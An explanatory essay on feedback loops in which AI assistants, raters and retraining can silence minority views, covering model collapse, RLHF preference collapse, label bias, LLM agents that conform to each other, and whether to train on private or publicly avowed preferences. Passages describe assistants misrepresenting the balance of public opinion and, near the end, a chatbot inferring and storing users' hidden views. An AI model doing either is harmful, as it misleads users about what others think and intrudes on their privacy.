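The loop requires every step. If users ignore what the assistant implies about public opinion, some dissenters may still keep quiet, but their number won't grow with each new model. If the developer collects no feedback from these users, their silence won't affect the next model. And if the next assistant looks up a reliable poll, it can report the true share of dissenters regardless of what the feedback record contains.

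### How far dissent can fall

A simple model shows how the links work together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A share π = 0.4 of people privately dissent from a popular view, and the current assistant shows a share m. Each dissenter speaks with probability

s = min(1, k × m)

where k measures how readily dissenters speak at a given level of apparent support. Everyone else always speaks. The next assistant shows the share of dissent on record:

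m(next) = πs / (πs + 1 − π)

The first assistant is accurate, so m starts at 0.4. If k is 2, then 80% of dissenters speak, and dissent makes up 0.32/0.92, or 35%, of the record. The second assistant shows 35% dissent, so 70% of dissenters speak, and dissent's share of the record falls again. The table gives the share of dissent that later assistants show.

| | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 | Eventually |
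|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.5 | 29% | 22% | 18% | 8% | 0% |
| k = 2 | 35% | 32% | 30% | 26% | 25% |
| k = 2.5 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| k = 1.5, but 10% of dissenters always speak | 30% | 25% | 23% | 20% | 19% |

Nobody changes their mind in any of these cases. Dissent disappears from the record if k is 1.5 or less and does not shrink if k is 2.5 or more. A small hard core of dissenters can prevent it from disappearing and encourages some more timid dissenters to speak. Smaller minorities are more vulnerable. If only 20% of people dissented, k would have to exceed 4 for their view to survive without a hard core.

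Real people probably respond much less strongly. With k at 2, each one-point drop in apparent support silences 2% of dissenters. The average correlation of 0.10 between the perceived climate of opinion and speaking, converted as before, implies about a third of 1%. If both sides respond at that rate, apparent support for a view held by 40% of people falls to 37% in the first round and settles at 35%. The distortion lasts, but support does not collapse. This estimate assumes that people judge public opinion entirely by what the assistant shows them.

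With the larger correlation of 0.34, which applies to conversations with family, friends or neighbours about issues people experience directly, the view would disappear within about five rounds. But there is no evidence that people treat an assistant's account of public opinion the way they treat their friends' opinions.

### Training on a model's own output

Researchers have studied parts of this loop, mostly without human participants. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fed back only text. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of the passages, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting real text. Their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 20 to 28 points higher than the first model's score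 of 34. The researchers call this decline model collapse. When each new model also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor.

Rare material disappears first because a finite sample can miss it. If a view appears in one of every 1,000 documents, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and a model trained only on that sample cannot bring it back. In the simplest version of the researchers' theory, one item eventually takes over, and each item's chance of doing so equals its original share. A view with a 40% share would therefore end up as the only one 40% of the time. Random sampling narrows the text without favouring the majority on average, whereas a spiral of silence always works against the side that looks smaller.

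People often keep or share only the outputs they like. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, showed that repeatedly retraining a model on such choices moves it towards people's preferences, even if those preferences never change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the preferences change too. In each of 20 rounds, an image model generated 10,000 pictures, a simulated user selected 5,000, and the researchers retrained the model on those. The user's taste then moved 1% of the way towards the model's average output.

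When the simulated user initially preferred aeroplanes, they rose from about 10% of the pictures to more than 95%. When the user preferred cats, cats took over instead. With a drift of 1% per round, more than 80% of the user's original taste remained at the end, so repeated selection must have caused most of the narrowing. Changing the speed of the drift did not change the overall pattern. A steady preference for conventional replies could therefore remove unconventional ones without any change in what people want, at least if the developer trained on nothing else.

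### Loops that change what people believe

Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested a human–AI feedback loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labeled 65% of new sets "more sad".

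New participants then judged more faces, saw the classifier's answer each time, and could change their own. The share of "more sad" answers they gave before seeing the classifier's answer for each set rose from about 50% to 61% by the last block of trials. When the researchers replaced the classifier with people, the bias did not grow.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a three-point lean towards "more sad", it reproduced that lean, but when the labels were random with the same lean, it answered "more sad" every time. If nothing in the pictures predicts the label, always giving the more common answer is the most accurate strategy. Raters without settled opinions also produce noisy labels, so training might turn their slight lean towards a respectable answer into a strong one.

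Nobody retrained the classifier on the second group's answers, so the experiment completed the loop only once. The task also had right answers, and participants had little reason to fear disapproval. They seem to have learned to judge the faces differently, which is closer to a sincere change of mind than to silence.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that such loops could fix a whole population on a false belief. In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users estimate an unknown quantity. Each user combines her own measurements with the AI's estimate, and the AI combines the users' estimates. The users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. They become confident in a false answer if

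(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each user's estimate and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the AI's, compared with her own evidence. With 100 users, lock-in requires both weights to be only slightly above 0.1. But if the AI averaged the users' estimates, giving each a weight of 0.01, the users would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence. The researchers acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large number of users does not by itself make lock-in likely.

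They also ran simulations in which 100 AI agents repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that summarised the agents' own beliefs. The agents converged near one extreme on all four topics, which came from a Reddit debating forum. Because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, the simulations show how lock-in could happen but don't measure how likely people are to behave this way.

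Their evidence from people comes from WildChat, a record of 167,062 users' conversations with older ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three model updates they could study. Over the whole period, however, diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the most active users, updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant.

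The researchers call this early evidence, because something else could have changed at the same time as the models. Users may also discuss a narrower range of moral subjects without holding false beliefs or hiding their opinions. In the mathematical model, everyone reports their beliefs honestly, so a secret ballot would find no hidden dissent. A randomised experiment would have to measure both private and expressed opinions to distinguish this kind of lock-in from a spiral of silence.

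### Narrower output from honest ratings

Retraining, the last step in the loop, can make a minority view less common in a chatbot's replies even when the feedback records that view accurately. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give an example in which 51% of raters prefer one of two replies. An accurate reward model gives that reply a slightly higher score. If training only maximises the score, the chatbot will always give that reply, even though 49% of raters preferred the other.

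Developers usually prevent such extremes by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from the model they started with, called the reference model. The best solution under this penalty gives each reply y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving the reply, r(y) is its reward score, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are only two replies, 40% of raters prefer the dissenting one, and β is 1. If the reference model gives both replies equally often, the trained chatbot gives the dissenting one 40% of the time. If the reference model gives it only 10% of the time, the result is

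(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 7%

A weaker penalty has a similar effect. With β at 0.1, the dissenting reply falls to about 2% even if the reference model gives both replies equally often. If the reference model never gives a reply, no rating can restore it. Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which training virtually ignores minority preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) applies the term to training without any penalty, and reports that the collapse disproportionately affects groups underrepresented in the preference data.

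Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the chatbot gives each reply as often as the reward model's preferences imply. In tests on two small models, this reduced the mismatch between the chatbot and the reward model by 29% and 41%. But the basic version often made the smaller model's text unnatural. They therefore applied the new term only to replies that the reference model was already reasonably likely to give, so views that rarely appeared in the reference model's replies would benefit little.

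Preference collapse could also start a spiral of silence. In the worked example, dissent stayed at 40% when k was 2.5. Suppose training squares the odds of the dissenting view, as it would with β at 0.5 and a reference model that gave both views equally often. The next four assistants would give the dissenting view 31%, 21%, 11% and 3% of the time. Dissenters fall silent because training exaggerated the majority's lead. They would all have spoken if the assistant had shown their true share.

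### Labels that favour the wrong feature

In RLHF, raters usually compare replies written by the model being trained. If its better replies happen to share an irrelevant feature, the labels will favour that feature too, because each label records only which reply the rater preferred. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately trained a model so that its good replies tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. After the model was trained further on those rankings, the share of its replies mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

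GPT-4.1 had no general preference for the word "AI". When two replies had similar content, it chose the one without the word 79% of the time. The researchers also had people label some of the replies. In 36% of the pairs, only the preferred reply mentioned "AI", and in 1%, only the rejected one did. This check was the only part of the study that involved people, and the researchers did not follow them to see whether the resulting model changed what they wrote or believed.

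"Tampering" does not imply that the model intended to influence its training. Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and the unwanted word themselves, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Something similar could plausibly happen with opinions. A model trained on many polished arguments for a popular view, and few for its rival, may write better replies when arguing for the popular view. Ratings based only on the writing would then train the reward model to give higher scores to that view as well as to good writing.

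When the researchers generated 16 replies and kept the one with the highest reward, a weak link between the word and reply quality raised the word's frequency from 11% to 33%. The frequency did not rise when replies with and without the word were about equally good. Developers might therefore reduce this risk by checking whether raters are comparing equally well-written replies on both sides of a contested question. Repeatedly collecting new labels from the updated model eventually slowed the growth of the bias, but response quality also improved more slowly.

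### Raters who check a model's suggestions

Some projects show workers a model's answer and ask them to correct it, so the model directly influences the feedback they give. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who marked the themes in quotations from community discussions. In the main task, on COVID-19 and vaccines, majority votes of five unaided workers matched 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested. When workers could see the suggestions, the figure was 81–87%, whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from an AI.

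Seeing AI suggestions changed which themes seemed important. Without them, the majority of workers found that speakers had based their decisions on data in only four quotations, compared with 19 when they saw suggestions. The workers were no faster with AI help, though most groups that had it felt more confident in their answers.

The task was subjective, and some suggestions may have helped workers notice themes they would have missed, so higher agreement with the model does not show that the labels got worse. It also does not show that workers hid their opinions, because they may have found the suggestions convincing or accepted them to save effort. The workers were also labelling themes, not choosing between chatbot replies.

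A much smaller test, in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), found less influence. Two people labelled the emotions in short texts, and agreement fell only slightly when the researchers hid the model's labels. Labelling took about 50% longer that way, so the researchers went back to showing the model's labels. With only two people, the test can't rule out a sizeable effect.

Suggestions can also make agreement between raters misleading. In the larger experiment, all five workers accepted 38% of GPT-4's labels when the screen highlighted them, and 8% when it showed no suggestions. A developer who measured quality by agreement would think the assisted labels were more reliable, even though the workers had all seen the same suggestions. Munir and colleagues add that when models label millions of items, people can check only a small sample.

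### Spirals among AI agents

AI models also judge replies and discuss questions with one another, so they could influence each other's opinions without human involvement. In Zhong, Fang and colleagues' *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025), 100 agents took turns rating a film from 1 to 10. The researchers varied whether each agent saw the average of the earlier ratings and whether it had a persona describing a person's job and interests. They tested GPT-4o-mini and several small open models.

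| | Agents saw the average | Agents did not see the average |
|---|---|---|
| With personas | Early disagreement gave way to a growing majority. | Ratings stayed varied, with no clear trend. |
| Without personas | Ratings stayed close to the early average. | Ratings were almost uniform and mostly positive. |

The researchers describe the growing majority as a spiral of silence that can occur without emotion. But one of their two measures of this growth was also close to its maximum when opinions barely changed, so the evidence for growth comes mainly from the other measure.

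The agents' behaviour was closer to conformity than to a spiral of silence, because every agent had to give a rating. It may not have involved preference falsification either, because the average rating is evidence about a film's quality, and a person who knew little about the film might reasonably follow it too. Asking the agents for a private rating after they had seen the average would have helped to distinguish a changed judgment from a hidden one, but the study did not do this.

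Noelle-Neumann's theory explains silence by fear of isolation, so it is misleading to call this the same phenomenon. The agents reproduced only the feedback between expressed opinions and the apparent climate of opinion. They may have done so because the models learned from text in which people conform, or because the prompt made the average seem relevant.

Anonymity can help a person who fears how others will react, but there is no reason to expect it to help an agent that treats the average rating as evidence. Hiding earlier ratings until each rater has given their own would remove the influence in either case. The same precaution makes sense for AI judges that score chatbot replies.

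### What can break the loop

Developers can weaken the loop with data that the model has not influenced. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, when 90% of the training data came from a fixed set of real images, the mix of pictures stayed nearly balanced whatever the simulated user had initially preferred. With 50% real images, the four categories that the researchers wanted to keep above 8% all fell below it. A smaller set of real images, chosen to include more of those categories, kept all four above 8% while making up a third of the training data. Which outside data developers choose can therefore matter as much as how much they use.

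When people hide their opinions, the outside data must also be private, because new public posts may leave out the same dissent. In the worked example with k at 1.5, dissent eventually vanishes. If private answers showing the true 40% dissent determine a tenth of what each new assistant shows, dissent settles at 17% instead. If they determine half, it settles at 32%.

Independent data may not be enough to counter deliberate manipulation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model from people who selected outputs to push it away from users' preferences.

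Competing assistants help only if they show users different things. Suppose half the dissenters in the worked example use an assistant that always reports the true 40%, and the other half use one trained on the public record. With k at 1.5, the second assistant's figure settles at 24% instead of falling to zero, because the accurate assistant keeps more dissenters talking. But two assistants trained on the same record would probably make similar mistakes. The nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested mostly shifted users' posts in the same direction, so having several companies does not guarantee independent accounts of public opinion.

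An outside event, such as a secret ballot, can reveal that a view is more common than it seemed. In the worked example with k at 2, the assistant might show 40% support after the ballot, but its successors drift back towards 25%. The increase can last if dissenters have thresholds for speaking, as in Kuran's theory of sudden cascades. Suppose they all speak when apparent support is at least 30%, and none speak below that. After a ballot showing 40%, they would all speak, which would keep the recorded share at 40%.

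An assistant that searches the news could spread the ballot result immediately. One that relies only on its training data would keep showing the old share until the developer updated it, which could delay a cascade among people who trusted it.

Who speaks early may also matter. In *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information*, Krishna, Shirado and colleagues (2026) simulated how competing true and false messages spread among people who become less willing to speak when they feel outnumbered. They compared the model with experiments in which people exchanged "safe" and "danger" signals about a possible disaster, and found no statistically significant difference between the two in when the signals peaked. In further simulations, giving accurate information early to people who seldom censored themselves limited the spread of the false message and could lead to a well-informed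 majority. The researchers tested this strategy only in simulation, and a developer who tried it would first need to know which message was true.

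## Should AI learn private or publicly avowed preferences?

A developer that audits its raters may find that they answer differently when they are anonymous than when a reviewer is watching. It then has to choose which answers to train on, though this choice arises only for raters who have a settled private preference, and some do not. Training on the private answers would include dissent that raters otherwise hide, but that is an improvement only if private preferences ought to count, which an audit cannot determine. Political thinkers have long had a similar debate about whether citizens should vote in secret.

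### The case for private preferences

The argument for training on private preferences has four premises:

1. A chatbot should serve the interests of the people it affects.
2. What people want when nobody is watching is better evidence of their interests than what they say under pressure.
3. Other people's disapproval may explain an answer, but it is not a reason for thinking the answer right.
4. Developers can remove the pressure by making answers untraceable, as governments did with the secret ballot.

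Brennan and Pettit's *Unveiling the Vote* traces the second premise to the utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and James Mill, who thought that if votes reveal what each person wants, counting them should select whatever satisfies people most overall. Libertarians can accept the same rule because, when a group has to decide together, counting everyone's preference is the next best thing to letting each person choose. Kuran's work gives a reason to be wary of relying on publicly avowed preferences instead, since an institution that most people privately dislike can last for generations if they keep praising it.

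Private preferences can also result from pressure, however. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, uses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes are sour because he cannot reach them. A woman whose family never let her take a job may sincerely not want one, and she would say so even in an anonymous survey. But her public answer would reflect the same pressure and might also hide some of what she thinks. This is a reason not to treat private preferences as final, but it isn't a reason to favor public ones.

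Brennan and Pettit doubt that secrecy reveals preferences. In their example, a middle-class American would be $12,000 better off under one presidential candidate but has at best a 1 in 12,000 chance of deciding the election, so voting for that candidate is worth at most a dollar to him. If his friends admire people who care about the poor, being able to say truthfully that he voted for the other candidate may be worth more to him. A rater whose choice is one of 100,000 has just as little at stake in the outcome. But secrecy evidently can change the result, because at Berkeley the side that won the anonymous vote lost the public one.

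The history of the ballot supports the fourth premise. In *Open Voting in General Elections*, Manin says that ordinary people in ancient Rome demanded secret voting because open voting favoured the upper classes. Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872, and it became standard in the United States about twenty years later. Manin argues that open voting would still be harmful today. Anyone could look up anyone's vote, but few people would bother to check on strangers, so voters would in practice answer to relatives, neighbours and colleagues, who are no wiser or less selfish than they are. Candidates could also check whether people had kept a bargain to vote for them, and the rich would be best placed to offer such bargains.

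This argument is even stronger for paid raters, who answer to a reviewer with power over their income.

### The case for avowed preferences

The philosopher John Stuart Mill once supported the secret ballot but later opposed it. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, he argued that a vote is power over other people, so the voter holds it in trust and owes the public an honest judgment, as a juror does. He thought many voters had "two sets of preferences", one on private grounds and one on public grounds, and would like to avow only the second. Secrecy lets them act on the first. He imagined an election that would decide whether married women could own property, and suggested that a man's wife and daughters were entitled to know how he had voted.

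Mill accepted that secret voting is the lesser evil where powerful people can coerce voters. But he thought that English landlords and employers were losing that power by 1861, and that the voter's own selfishness had become the greater danger. He answered the claim that disapproval is no reason for anything by arguing that people who expect to defend themselves make sure beforehand that they can, and that this does most good to those who disagree with the majority.

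Lever (2007), in *Mill and the Secret Ballot*, objects that Mill treats voters like legislators. A legislator makes binding decisions for other people, while a voter can only help to accept or reject a candidate, and even that depends on how everyone else votes. People also normally hold trusts for those who cannot act for themselves, whereas fellow voters can. Lever thinks voting is a right, though one that can carry duties, just as the right to free speech does not entitle anyone to endanger others.

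Raters fit Mill's description better than voters do, because a rater acts for a chatbot's future users, most of whom have no part in rating its replies. But if she owes anyone an account of her answers, she owes it to those users, and showing her answers to a contractor's reviewer does not give them one.

Brennan and Pettit revive Mill's proposal in a milder form. They want people to vote for what they judge best for everyone, and they expect voting openly to help because a voter who may have to defend her choice will look for reasons that others can accept. Nobody would keep a record of votes. People would walk to one booth or another where friends might see them. Voters could not choose secrecy, because some would choose it out of laziness or timidity.

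One objection to open voting is that people would vote as their friends wished. Brennan and Pettit reply that people in a pluralistic society move in such varied circles that they could not please everyone, so their safest course would be to have a good argument for their vote. They concede that this may fail in closed, homogeneous communities, and that secrecy is better where voters face intimidation. Both concessions apply to many raters, who answer to a single reviewer and could lose their jobs. The Berkeley experiment is also discouraging, because students mostly responded to publicity by abstaining, which requires no argument. *Against the secret ballot* (2013), a later case for modified open voting, centres on shame but acknowledges that shame creates its own problems.

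### Hypocrisy and laundered preferences

Speaking in public might improve people's preferences even if they begin by pretending. According to Elster, a speaker in a public debate cannot argue for a policy just because it is good for her, so she has to talk about the common good, and after doing so for long enough, she may come to care about it. Elster later called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", according to Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*.

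Elster has doubts about both steps. People can usually find a theory on which the policy that benefits them also benefits the country. And someone who comes to share the majority's view may do so from a drive to be like others, not because an argument persuaded her. In *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, Elster accepts that publicity makes people behave as an impartial person would, but not that it makes them impartial.

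He also compared the American constitutional convention of 1787, which met in secret, with the French constituent assembly of 1789, which met in public. The American debates were often well reasoned and delegates could change their minds, but delegates also struck hard bargains, including one between slaveholding and commercial interests. The French speakers appealed to principle but played to the audience. Publicity discouraged openly selfish arguments and made it harder to back down from bad ones.

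Hypocrisy can have this civilising effect only if people have to give reasons, which most rating tasks don't require. A rater who prefers one reply but clicks on the more respectable one hides her preference without hearing or making an argument. Written explanations would make her more like Elster's debater, provided that readers judge her reasoning and not her conclusion.

Another way to deal with objectionable preferences is to filter them out before counting. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this "laundering preferences" and, according to Elster, thought people could acceptably do it by censoring themselves. In a 1977 essay, the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi proposed a more definite filter that would exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians count other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill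 towards everyone cannot require helping one person to hurt another.

Self-censorship filters out whatever people are afraid to say, including tolerant views in an intolerant town, while Harsanyi's rule filters out hostility, however popular it is. But resentment can also be a complaint about injustice, as when a worker resents a colleague's higher pay for the same job. Harsanyi could reply that she may want equal pay without wishing the colleague harm, and that only the wish to harm should be excluded. That distinction is reasonable, but a developer cannot tell her motive from her ratings. Harsanyi's filter must also keep ordinary self-interest, which Mansbridge, in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, considers a legitimate part of public debate.

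A developer could avoid judging motives by limiting harm directly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise total welfare while capping the loss to any person or group. Suppose 70 people each gain one unit of welfare if a chatbot tells a certain kind of joke whenever it can, and the 30 people mocked by the jokes each lose two. The total gain is 70 − 60 = 10, so a developer who considered only the total would allow the jokes. If nobody may lose more than one unit, the chatbot can tell the jokes at most half as often.

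This method still depends on honest reports. If the 30 people laugh along and record no loss, the cap will not protect them. Wojtowicz and colleagues also study rules that remove any strategic advantage from misreporting, such as following one randomly chosen person's preferences. Even under such a rule, a person who fears her neighbours' disapproval would still have a reason to misreport.

### Four cases

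Each rule works well in some situations and badly in others. The table compares what a chatbot would learn in four invented cases.

| Case | Training on private preferences | Training on avowed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden prejudice:** a rater enjoys replies that demean immigrants, but marks them as offensive when a reviewer is watching. | It learns to demean immigrants. | It learns to treat immigrants with respect. |
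| **Hidden dissent:** most men in a town privately accept that women may work outside the home, but say they oppose it. | It learns that the ban has little support. | It learns that people want the ban. |
| **Private taste:** a reader loves romance novels, but tells everyone she prefers Tolstoy. | It recommends books she enjoys. | It recommends books she won't finish. |
| **Difficult commitment:** a man has promised his family that he will stop gambling, but late at night he wants to bet. | It helps him find a betting site. | It helps him keep his promise. |

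An AI trained on private preferences learns the wrong thing from the prejudiced rater and the gambler, while one trained on avowed preferences learns the wrong thing from the dissenters and the reader.

The gambler may also privately want to stop, as someone who favours private preferences could argue, but then he has two private preferences, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. Following avowed preferences could also be wrong for him if he made the promise only to end an argument. He also needs a chatbot that takes his temptation into account, since one that relied only on his promise would have no reason to offer help.

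Kuran's model shows how open debate about the ban on women's work can fail to start because everyone in the town is waiting for somebody else to go first. This weakens a possible argument for learning avowed preferences, which is that open debate would eventually discredit the ban.

The prejudiced rater and the dissenting men are the hardest to tell apart, because both hide an unpopular view about how to treat others and the data look the same. Distinguishing the unjust view from the one that opposes an injustice takes a moral judgment that no survey method can supply, and people will often disagree about it. Some supporters of the Berkeley proposal, for example, might see prejudice in the votes that disappeared when voting became public, while its opponents might see honest dissent.

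### What the rater was asked to provide

A developer can resolve part of the disagreement by deciding what role its raters should play. Coyne recommends deciding separately for each kind of question whether raters should extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence or exercise authority on the public's behalf. The last column of the table below adds the answer each role seems to call for.

| Question | Role that Coyne recommends | Answer the developer needs |
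|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with some evidence | What the designers would choose, perhaps informed by what raters privately like |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | What the rater really believes |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about the community's preferences | The rater's private opinion, or her honest estimate of other people's |
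| Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 American election, or refuse? | Authority | What the rater judges best for the public |

A rater whose role is to extend the designers' judgment should set aside both her prejudices and her dissent. The company then should not describe the result as what the public wants. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch between the raters' role and the company's description misattribution, and warns that a company could use it to shift responsibility for harmful outputs onto its raters.

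Evidence that a word is offensive can mean that people privately find it offensive or that they would criticise someone for using it. Suppose 30% of people privately find a word offensive, but 90% would criticise a colleague for using it. A chatbot trying not to hurt its user needs the first figure, while one helping her write to her whole office needs the second. Public preferences are worth recording even when they are insincere, because they show what will get someone into trouble, but it would be a mistake to present them as what people privately think.

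Mill's argument is strongest when raters exercise authority, because they are then making decisions for other people. But Coyne thinks raters can have such authority only if they are a random or representative group and independent of the designers. A company that dismisses raters for disagreeing with it, or lets a reviewer pressure them, destroys that independence. If raters should be open about their judgments, they should explain them to the public, not to the company.

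### Standards in place of preferences

Some researchers think AI shouldn't be trained to follow preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences don't capture what people value, and that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on. A good librarian, for example, helps readers find romance novels whether or not they admit to their friends that they like them, and doesn't insult immigrants to please a reader.

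This approach gives better answers than either rule in those two cases. It helps less with the dissenters, because people have to negotiate the standards, and they may hide their views in a negotiation as easily as in a rating. In collective constitutional AI, which Coyne describes, a group from outside the company chooses a model's principles. If such a group in the invented town met in front of their neighbours, they might well write the ban into the chatbot's principles.

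### Intermediate positions

One compromise is to use different rules for personal and collective questions. Elster thinks a consumer's wishes should be decisive when her choice affects only her, but not a citizen's wishes when the choice affects others. Even Mill accepted secret votes on admitting members to a private club, because members may choose their company as they please and secrecy avoids quarrels.

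A chatbot could follow a user's private taste in novels while following a public standard when it describes other people. Reward models complicate this because they pool many people's ratings, so one rater's taste influences the replies everyone gets. Individual settings would limit the effect of each person's taste to their own replies. But this compromise between private taste and public standards does not help distinguish prejudice from dissent, since both concern other people.

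A second compromise is to keep answers private but make reasons public. Italy's 1946 constituent assembly did something similar by drafting in closed commissions and debating in open session. Damele describes a Christian Democrat who came to partly agree with a Communist leader's position in one of these commissions, which would have been much harder in public. In *Open-Secret Voting*, Vermeule considers procedures that combine an open vote with a secret one.

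When collecting ratings, a developer could gather untraceable answers, then ask for reasons on each side and publish them without names. The developer would give weight to a private preference on a collective question only if somebody had offered a reason for it that the people affected could take seriously. The preference of the men who privately accept women's work would easily pass this test, because they could cite a family's income or a woman's own wishes, and none of them would have to be the first to say so in public. "I enjoy seeing immigrants insulted" would not pass. This approach preserves the value of Mill's demand for reasons without the threat to the individual.

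A prejudiced person may pass this test by finding a respectable argument, as Elster's doubts about public debate suggest, and articulate people will find one more easily than others. Somebody must also decide which reasons pass. But others can at least answer a published reason, which they can't do with a hidden preference or an unexplained click.

A third compromise is to follow the preferences that people would have on reflection. Harsanyi thought we should count a person's true preferences, those she would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. This suits the gambler, who on reflection probably wishes he wanted to gamble less, and it may help the woman whose family never let her work. Elster, however, admits that he cannot give a positive account of what makes a preference a person's own.

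Nobody can observe what a person would want after ideal reflection, so a developer might substitute its own view. It would be safer to give people relevant information and time to think, ask them again in private, and accept their answers. Only some prejudiced people would change their minds, so the developer would still need a limit on harm.

### Who may discount a hidden preference

Any rule that excludes some preferences gives power to whoever applies it. Elster considers the objection that power-seeking people would take control of such a rule and make it worse than the preferences it was meant to exclude. In the town that forbids women to work, for example, the authorities might classify support for women's work as antisocial.

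Raters, the developer or a representative panel could decide which preferences an AI learns. If raters decided by censoring themselves, the result would depend on what they were afraid to say. If the developer decided, people would know whom to blame, but a few unelected employees would be settling public controversies. A representative panel would be more legitimate on contested questions, but it could still outvote an unpopular minority.

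Whoever decides which preferences to exclude, a written rule is better than relying on raters to hide views a reviewer might disapprove of. A company that publishes a rule against demeaning immigrants can apply it to private answers after collecting them and report how many it discarded, and others can criticize the rule if it is too broad. When raters hide the same preferences from a reviewer, neither the company nor anyone else knows what was excluded.

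Uncovering a hidden preference may also wrong the person who chose to hide it. She may have kept quiet to protect herself or because she considers her opinion private. Brennan and Pettit would not let her keep her vote secret, but Lever thinks privacy matters to democratic politics for more than prudential reasons. On that view, a rater should not have to justify her silence.

Researchers can respect that silence and still study hidden opinion, for example with list experiments that participants are free to decline. But in a small group, even a total can expose individuals. If an anonymous poll of a five-person team is unanimous, anyone who sees the result knows how each member voted.

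Inferring one person's hidden opinion from her conversations is a more serious intrusion. A user who asks for a neutral summary of a dispute has not agreed to let the chatbot guess her side, store the guess in a profile and train on it. Silence also protects people poorly once others start to interpret it. Mill observed that a landlord or employer who feels entitled to dictate someone's vote takes an evasive answer as proof of disobedience. A chatbot that treated reluctance to answer as evidence of an unpopular opinion would put its users in the same position as that voter.
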